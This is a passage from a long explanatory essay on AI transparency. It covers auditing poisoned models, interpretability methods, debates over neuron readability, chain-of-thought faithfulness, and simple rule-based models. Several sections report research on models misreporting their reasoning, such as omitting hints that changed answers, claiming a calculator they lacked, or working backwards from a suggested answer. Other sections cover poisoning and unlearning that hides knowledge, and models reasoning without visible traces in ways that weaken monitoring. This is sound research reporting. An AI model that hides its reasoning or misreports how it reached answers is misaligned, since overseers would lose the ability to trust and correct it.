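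In a large network, many units are inactive on any given input, so an odd one does not stand out. Zingg and colleagues report that tools for detecting poisoned models, including those that use the weights, can be effective but often fail on models whose bad behaviour needs no trigger. Access improves an auditor's chances of finding the problem but does not guarantee it.

Auditors can have full access to a model without the public having it. A developer can let a government inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement, which keeps the weights away from people who would strip out its safety training. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards for such audits. But Zingg and colleagues point out that fewer people then examine the model, and that those who do still have no practical way to confirm that a large model came from the data and code they were shown.

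## Can interpretability methods turn access into understanding?

An auditor who has a model's weights still has to turn billions of numbers into something a person can follow. The result will be far shorter than the model, so it will leave things out. Søgaard compares the task to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a one-page summary has to omit most of the book and a half-page summary even more.

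### Brevity and faithfulness

Søgaard treats the search for an explanation as a problem of making a sum of two terms as small as possible. In symbols, the best explanation *E* of a model *M* is the one with the lowest value of

mismatch(*E*, *M*) + λ × size(*E*)

The mismatch measures how far the explanation departs from the model, for example the share of loan applications on which their outputs differ. The size might be the number of rules in the explanation. The number λ (lambda) sets how much an extra rule must reduce the mismatch to be worth including.

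Suppose the bank's engineer has three candidate explanations of the network. The first has one rule, that a missed payment means refusal, and it mispredicts the network's decision on 12% of applications. The second has three rules and mispredicts 5%, and the third has forty rules and mispredicts 1%.

| Explanation | Mismatch | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 0.01 | Total if λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
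| 1 rule | 0.12 | **0.17** | 0.13 | 0.1205 |
| 3 rules | 0.05 | 0.20 | **0.08** | 0.0515 |
| 40 rules | 0.01 | 2.01 | 0.41 | **0.03** |

Each candidate explanation scores best at some value of λ, and nothing in the network determines which value is right. An applicant who wants one sentence needs a high λ, while an auditor with a month to spare can use a low one. The formula also doesn't define a mismatch. If it compares only outputs, an explanation can have no mismatch and still describe a different calculation from the one the network performs.

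### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation

Many methods explain a model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that such an explanation is either unnecessary or sometimes false. If the simpler model always matched the original, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who cannot tell which explanations are wrong has little reason to trust the explanations or the original model.

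Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the program's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear, and may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. A rule based on race could therefore predict the scores fairly well even if the program never used race.

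Explanations can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute", and they look almost the same. The maps show where the relevant information is in the image, but not how the network uses it. Rudin prefers to call such results "trends" or "summaries of predictions", and for important decisions would replace the black box with a model simple enough to understand.

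The dilemma applies to explanations that are themselves models, which is how Rudin defines "explanation", but not to a single true statement about a decision. For example, "The bank would have approved this application without the missed payment" can be exactly right even though it could not replace the network. The 10% of failures may also do less harm than Rudin suggests, because a bank can check whether the network and the explanation agree on an application. But the two might agree for different reasons, as in the COMPAS example, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal this.

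### Fleisher's reply

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that explanation models calculate differently from the original model and sometimes produce different outputs, but denies that they therefore give little understanding, because many good scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, yet students who learn the law understand gases better.

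Biologists use models to explain why vampire bats feed regurgitated blood to others that failed to find a meal. One model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance, which makes it easier to see how animals that return favours can do better in the long run.

Fleisher's test case is LIME, a widely used method for explaining single decisions. To explain a refused loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and records how the network scores each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The features with the largest coefficients in this linear model are the explanation.

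Fleisher gives three signs that a falsehood in a model is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake, and finds all three in LIME. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to grasp. It marks what does not matter, as when LIME sets a feature's weight to zero. It also isolates the pattern the user cares about, as when LIME leaves out large changes that an applicant is unlikely to make. These signs are not proof, because a mistake can also make a model simpler, and the model must also predict well.

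The eight-number network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 shows how such an explanation can be both useful and false. When both inputs are 1, the network outputs 0, and changing either one to 0 makes it output 1. The linear model 2 − *a* − *b* fits these three results. It is correct for anyone who can change only one input, but if both change to 0, it predicts 2 while the network outputs 0.

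So Fleisher's reply succeeds when someone has checked the explanation over the range of changes that matter to the user and found that its errors lie outside that range. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, and they have a more accurate equation to compare it with. An engineer is in an even better position, because they can run the network on any altered application and compare its output with what the explanation predicts.

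The reply fails when the explanation is false about what the user wants to know. A physicist can ignore the attraction between molecules when estimating the pressure in a tyre, but not when explaining why a gas turns into a liquid. Likewise, someone who asks whether COMPAS uses race cannot accept an explanation that is wrong about race. Fleisher similarly says that a bank does not respect an applicant's right to an explanation if it tells her that her income was too low when something else drove the decision.

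LIME has exposed at least one serious fault, in a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But Fleisher concedes that current methods may often fall short of the standard for a good scientific model. LIME and a similar method, SHAP, often identify different features as the most important in the same decision, and adversarial attacks can defeat some of the methods. He concludes only that such methods could in principle give real understanding.

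### Looking inside the network

LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas mechanistic interpretability makes use of access to the weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The explanations are still summaries, but researchers can compare them with the network's internal computations as well as its outputs.

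The work starts with finding features, the properties that a network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Many neurons, or hidden units, seemed to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one feature each, as researchers had first hoped. This is called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons spreads each feature over several neurons.

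For example, two neurons can represent three things that rarely occur together. Suppose a cat adds 1 to the first neuron, a car adds 1 to the second, and a violin subtracts 1 from both. Each neuron responds to two unrelated objects, but if only one of the three is present, the two values together identify it. If all three are present, the values cancel to zero, and the network cannot distinguish the picture from one with none of them.

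To separate such mixtures, researchers train a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It converts the neurons' readings into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximately reconstructs the readings from that list. In the example, the readings (−1, −1) would become (0, 0, 1), where the last place stands for the violin. Training balances reconstructing the readings accurately against using few places, which is the same compromise between faithfulness and brevity. Researchers then name each place by looking at the inputs that activate it.

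The next step is to trace how features affect one another. In the simplest case, researchers multiply a feature's activity by the strength of its connection to a later feature to calculate how much the earlier feature contributes to the later one. They then assemble the connected features into a proposed circuit. To test it, they intervene by switching a feature off or turning it up, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

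In 2025 Anthropic combined these steps in what it called attribution graphs. Each graph covers one prompt and maps the active features and their contributions to the answer. When researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step. But the researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

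The graphs also did not explain how the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, select the words to draw on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a small study of this process. The same model answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer.

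The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, and that this interaction kept attention heads from using the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. The result is preliminary and concerns one narrow behaviour, but it meets a demand that Rudin's COMPAS example suggests, because the researchers changed the supposed cause inside the model and showed that the output changed with it.

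### What single neurons do

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought single neurons were unreadable. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding. In its study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost no neuron in the original network's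 last layer was easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to ordinary design flaws. In a better-designed network of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts for lack of room, since the smallest versions would then have been the most confusing.

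For language models, Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and called the two sides "poles". In early checks of one open model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some jobs look unrelated until one traces how they developed in training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one includes and what counts as a single job.

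Other researchers reached compatible results by different routes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found in January that circuits described in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those described with sparse autoencoders. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it seems to mix unrelated subjects, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of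 the cases they sampled.

These findings suggest that a neuron's contribution is not usually an arbitrary mixture, even though many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. They therefore weaken the case for training a second network before studying the first. Skipping that step would remove one layer of approximation from an explanation.

Knowing what a model's individual neurons do is still far from understanding how the whole model works. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, responded to Cammarata's essay by putting the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's concerns the whole computation and Cammarata's concerns the roles of individual neurons.

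The number of parts is another obstacle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. They tested this on a model that sends each token through a few chosen groups of neurons. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

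inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Within families of similar models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. An explanation in terms of neurons therefore has more to cover as models grow, even if every neuron is perfectly clear.

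### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will give one.

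*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its internal activity that matched whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some matches were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, and it predicted the sentiment with some success.

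Correcting for the number of tests removes the chance matches, but the probe's success is not just luck. Random weights scramble the words of a review but don't necessarily erase their information, so a probe may recover some of it. The probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. An engineer who used a probe to find a "district" signal inside the bank's network would not yet know whether the district affected anyone's score.

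Other methods have the same problem as probes. The paper lists studies in which saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches all produced plausible explanations of random networks. Even some causal methods, which intervene on the network, have done so.

The proposed remedy begins by running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. Suppose a probe scores higher on the trained network than on all 20 random copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have only about a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of scoring highest. When the researchers applied such a test to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much weaker. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model.

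Researchers can use other comparisons to answer narrower questions. Scrambling only one part of the network tests whether a finding depends on that part, and examining partly trained versions shows when in training the finding appears. The paper also recommends that researchers state how uncertain an explanation is and whether they claim that the network only contains certain information or also uses it. Tigges and colleagues take a similar precaution when they compare neurons with random directions in the network's activity.

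### When several explanations fit

Beating a random network is a weak test of an explanation, because several contradictory explanations of a trained network may pass every such test. Suppose the bank's network has two routes to a refusal. One responds to the missed payment, and the other to the low credit rating that the missed payment caused. Either route alone is enough to produce the refusal.

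An engineer who runs only the payment route will see a refusal and may conclude that this route is the mechanism. A colleague who runs only the rating route will conclude the same about that one. If they switch off one route at a time, the network still refuses each time, so they may decide that neither route matters. They have to switch off both together to see that either one is enough to cause the refusal. The first engineer would expect the network to approve the applicant once she gets the record of the missed payment corrected, but it would refuse her again if her rating stayed low.

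*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes overdetermination as common in neural networks. When researchers disable one part of a network, others often compensate. Studies of toy networks have found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, even among circuits that were faithful and as small as possible. Preferring the simplest explanation therefore does not always identify a single circuit.

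The paper gives a general definition of an explanation's error that makes Søgaard's mismatch term more exact:

*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* gives)

Here *e* is an explanation, and *D* measures how far apart the two answers to a question are. One possible question is what the output would be if a certain unit were switched off. The researcher decides which questions to include, how much weight each gets, and what form of explanation to allow. Once those choices are made, the error is a matter of fact. If one explanation has a lower error than all the others, the problem is "identifiable". If several tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of an arbitrary one.

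In the bank example, the two engineers' explanations do equally well if the only question is what each route does by itself. If we also ask what happens when the routes are switched off, separately and together, neither explanation answers every question correctly. A third explanation, that either route is enough, does. The paper's main remedy for overdetermination is to ask more questions of this kind. Unlike neuroscientists, engineers can intervene on any part of the system, but they do not know beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

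*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions some researchers' assumption that a network has one true breakdown into parts, which better methods will find. Depending on the settings, sparse autoencoders divide the same activity into a few broad features or many narrow ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between them. The paper points out that biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules without treating any one level as the true one. It argues that researchers should judge a breakdown by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

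This works when the explanations describe the same mechanism at different levels. It does not help with the bank's two engineers, because they disagree about what will happen to the applicant, and at most one of them can be right, whatever their purposes.

Williams and colleagues also find that researchers have not settled on a meaning for "feature". They use the word both for something inside the model, such as a neuron, and for what it represents, such as a curve. They also have not agreed on what makes an internal component represent one thing rather than another. It might be the inputs that activate the component, its effect on the output, or both. The "John" neuron, for example, represents two unrelated subjects if judged by its inputs but one name if judged by its effect. So part of the disagreement over whether neurons mix concepts is about what representing a concept requires, and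 more data will not resolve that part.

The same uncertainty affects attempts to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers would first have to say what deception is and which internal states it requires.

### Useful results without full understanding

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its focus. For years the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why a model misbehaved. These tasks require reliable answers to particular questions, not an account of the whole network. One reason for the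 change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested how well single neurons detect harmful text. They chose neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who only wants to flag harmful text may therefore do better with a trained classifier than with an interpretable method.

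Neurons were more useful for questions that an auditor could not answer from a model's outputs. Shone and Dunlap compared models before and after further training, and the neurons that had changed helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. These models scored lower on a test of that information, which would suggest to someone without access to the weights that the training had worked. But most of the training methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge inside the models without removing it.

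## Does a language model's written reasoning make it transparent?

Interpretability researchers have to translate a network's activity into words, but many language models already write out their reasoning in plain language before they answer. This text is called a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. Suppose the bank replaced its scoring network with such a model. Before refusing the applicant, the model might write that her income covers the repayments but that the payment she missed in March counts for more. The loan officer, the engineer and the applicant could all read that in a minute, without access to the weights.

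However, a trace does not record the computation that produced it. A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the network passes all the text so far through its layers, calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, and adds it to the text. A trace of 500 tokens therefore comes from 500 passes, each with perhaps billions of multiplications, and shows only the token picked at the end of each pass. An ordinary program can log each step as it happens because a programmer has added instructions to do so, but nobody has added such instructions to a language model. Developers train it to predict text and to reach good answers, and it can do both without describing its own operations correctly.

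A language model's written reasoning affects its computation, because the model takes those tokens as input when it generates later ones. But the reasoning can still mislead a reader, because the answer may not depend on the written steps or may depend on something they leave out.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added two-digit numbers. The researchers asked for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, so the model could not write out any steps. Their attribution graph showed separate routes working in parallel, rather than a memorised answer or the method taught in school, both of which they had considered possible.

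One route estimated the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. Another route computed only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, the estimate only had to be within five of the right answer.

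The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This explanation is easy to follow and the method does give 95, but the model had reached the answer in a different way. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to do them directly, without such examples.

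The difference matters when predicting how a change inside the model would affect its answer. Suppose an engineer altered the last-digit route so that it registered 1 and 1 instead of 6 and 9. Someone who believed the model's explanation would predict 82, because under the school method the last digit would be 2 and there would be nothing to carry. But the parallel routes would give 92, because the estimate would still be near 92 and the last digit would be 2. The researchers made a similar change in a different task, predicting the year in a journal citation. When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

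Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm rather than the school method. The algorithm works much like moving five hours on from nine o'clock to reach two o'clock.

Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so other routes may also have contributed to the sum. The model also explained itself after answering, so its explanation was not a reasoning trace. But the researchers found similar mismatches in some of the steps that the model wrote before answering. Its steps for the square root of 0.64 matched the graph, which showed it working out the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator,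 but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

In another version of the cosine problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which it wrote down as the cosine, although its written reasoning went from the cosine to the answer. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the written steps led to that answer instead. The model still gave 8 as the square root of 64, whatever they suggested.

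### Hints that the trace leaves out

Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to interpret the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. To test thousands of traces, researchers instead plant cues that are likely to influence the answers to questions, then check whether the cues appear in the traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the cues.

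In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the method to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, it was mentioned in 25% of Claude's traces and 39% of DeepSeek's. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers also studied reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. When this training made models use hints more often, the hints still appeared in fewer than 2% of the traces.

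Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each kind of hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that wrong answer, Young counted it as influenced. In the main analysis, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace openly relied on the hint. The table gives the results for the five kinds of hint that added text to the question. (The sixth only changed the order of the options, and it rarely influenced the answer.)

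| Content of the hint | Share of influenced cases in which the trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

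The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. Traces included hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency, so a reader would get less warning of the more ordinary influences. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%.

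These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The strictest method required the reasoning to rely on the hint, while the others could also count a mere mention. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 68.3% by the strictest method and 98.9% by the most generous, which moved it from seventh place to first. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main analysis, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The experiments show that traces often leave out something that changed the answer, but they do not give a reliable figure for how often.

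People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers may omit the hint because they are short. Either way, an applicant who saw only the bank's letter would miss most of what the trace contained.

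### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace that leaves things out could still contain steps that the model uses. Hao, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) by inserting sentences into the traces of three models. For instance, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then started the trace with a reason to leave him out, either an extreme one, such as hatred of humans, or a superficially plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

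Across 50 such questions, the expected item appeared in over 99% of the original lists. After the researchers inserted an extreme reason into the traces, the expected item appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those from two Qwen models. The traces therefore affected the answers.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. With extreme reasons, DeepSeek-R1 gave the inserted reason 5.1% of the time, the larger Qwen model 17.9%, and the smaller one 1.0%. With plausible reasons, the rates rose to 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. Otherwise the models usually offered an unrelated justification, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. The researchers asked this after every altered run, even when the item was still on the list. That lowers the rates somewhat, especially for DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, because it kept the item 44% of the time. But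 asking when the item was still listed cannot explain the very low rates for extreme reasons, since the item was usually missing from those lists.

A trace can thus be better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards. If the applicant asks the bank's model why it refused her, its reply is new text and may not match the reasoning it wrote a moment earlier. Models' statements about their own confidence can also be unreliable. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that models from four families tended to report higher confidence in made-up answers than in correct ones.

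### Tasks that require written steps

Hint experiments test written reasoning where it is likely to be least informative, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without writing anything down. Long calculations are different because a network's fixed number of layers limits how many successive steps it can carry out before it produces the next token. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input.

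Suppose a model cannot multiply 4,817 by 3,962 without writing. It might write the partial products 9,634, 289,020, 4,335,300 and 14,451,000, and add them to get 19,084,954. An engineer can check whether the model uses these numbers by changing 9,634 to 9,734 and letting it continue. If the total rises by 100, the written number was part of the calculation. In earlier experiments of this kind, Lanham and colleagues shortened the written reasoning or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

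A trace can therefore be useful evidence even if it is not a complete account. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers monitor traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. It accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, and warns that traces may stop being useful in this way as developers change how they build models.

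This defence only partly helps the loan applicant. The model might need to write down her debts, add them up and compare them with her income, and those could be exactly the steps it used. But her district could also lower her score without appearing in the trace, because the model doesn't need written calculations for such a simple influence.

The bank can check for this by running altered applications, as it can with any other model. The engineer can use the trace to decide what to change first, but has to think of the factors it leaves out.

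### Models that need to write less

Traces will be less useful as evidence if models can solve hard problems without them. By 2026 this ability was growing quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

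*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a similar result on a wider set of tasks. It estimates how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time without writing out its reasoning. For Astra, this was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all the tasks in the set. The same researchers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

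A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out useful steps when it has the chance. But The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported in September that safety researchers thought Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model through its trace, in documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

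Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this difficulty as reassuring, because models with little control over their reasoning cannot easily make it misleading. In AISI's later tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to. They still struggled to do so throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words, and the tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

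OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text reason better without a trace, and that some changes to a network's design also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its trace. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as developers build more intelligent models.

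## Do simple, readable models solve the problem?

Researchers who study a network's weights or its written reasoning are trying to understand a model that nobody designed to be read. Another option is to use a model that people can follow from the start. People who can see a model like the bank's six-line points table can also understand it, as the argument for transparency requires. Rudin considers explanations of black boxes unreliable and recommends readable models for all high-stakes decisions.

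### Three rules instead of 130 questions

COMPAS, the courts' program for predicting new arrests, takes more than 130 factors into account. Rudin compares it with this model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
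4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS learned it from the records of Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list of rules that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules

This has the same form as Søgaard's formula for choosing an explanation, except that the first term compares a model's predictions with what happened to real people. If λ is 0.005, each extra rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. Searching for the best list of rules can take impossibly long in the worst case, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

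*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that, across ten splits of the data, the rule lists CORELS learned were right about 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. Accuracy varied from split to split by more than this 0.5-point difference, so the two were about equally accurate, and neither was very accurate.

Both also had much higher false positive rates for Black people than for white people, which means they more often predicted an arrest that did not happen. A readable model can therefore be as unfair as a secret one. But anyone can see that the list relies on prior offences and can argue about whether the police record those equally for everyone.

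Short models have practical advantages too. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, a form with 130 questions has a 73% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three has a 3% chance. A judge who reads the list can also see that it ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores the charge's seriousness as well, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

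The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. So the example shows that a simple public model can match a secret one, but the bank's engineer is not troubled by secrecy.

A contest about credit is closer to the engineer's problem. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on FICO's data. Rudin's own team won a prize with an interpretable model in which each input adds separately to the total.

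### What a readable model could tell the applicant

Even when a model is too long to take in, the reason for a decision can be short. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets any of a list of conditions, such as having four bad debts, or having both a short credit history and one bad debt. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the lender only has to show a refused applicant one that applies to her, because that condition alone was enough for a refusal.

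This is a true and complete reason for the refusal, and no one can easily get such a reason from the bank's network. It may not tell the applicant how to get the loan, because she may also meet other conditions for refusal, but the lender can easily list them all.

Applicants might also exploit rules they can read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that people can improve their credit score by asking for higher credit limits, which lowers the share of available credit they use but doesn't make them more likely to repay. Rudin replies that a scoring system people can game was probably badly designed, since people should have to become more creditworthy to raise their score. That is a good standard, but it is hard to meet when a lender can only measure signs of reliability.

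Rudin suggests two policies that governments could adopt. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Without such policies, Rudin sees no solution to the problem that companies earn money from secret models but could not charge for a three-rule model that fits on a card.

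A ban would require regulators to decide what counts as equal performance. Suppose the bank says its network is right 0.3 percentage points more often than the best points table. The difference is too small for a modest test to detect reliably, but over a million applications it amounts to 3,000 more correct decisions. Regulators would also have to decide which models are interpretable, and Rudin holds that no single definition fits every field. The reporting rule avoids most of these problems because it only requires the bank to publish both figures and defend its choice.

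### Where simple models are as accurate

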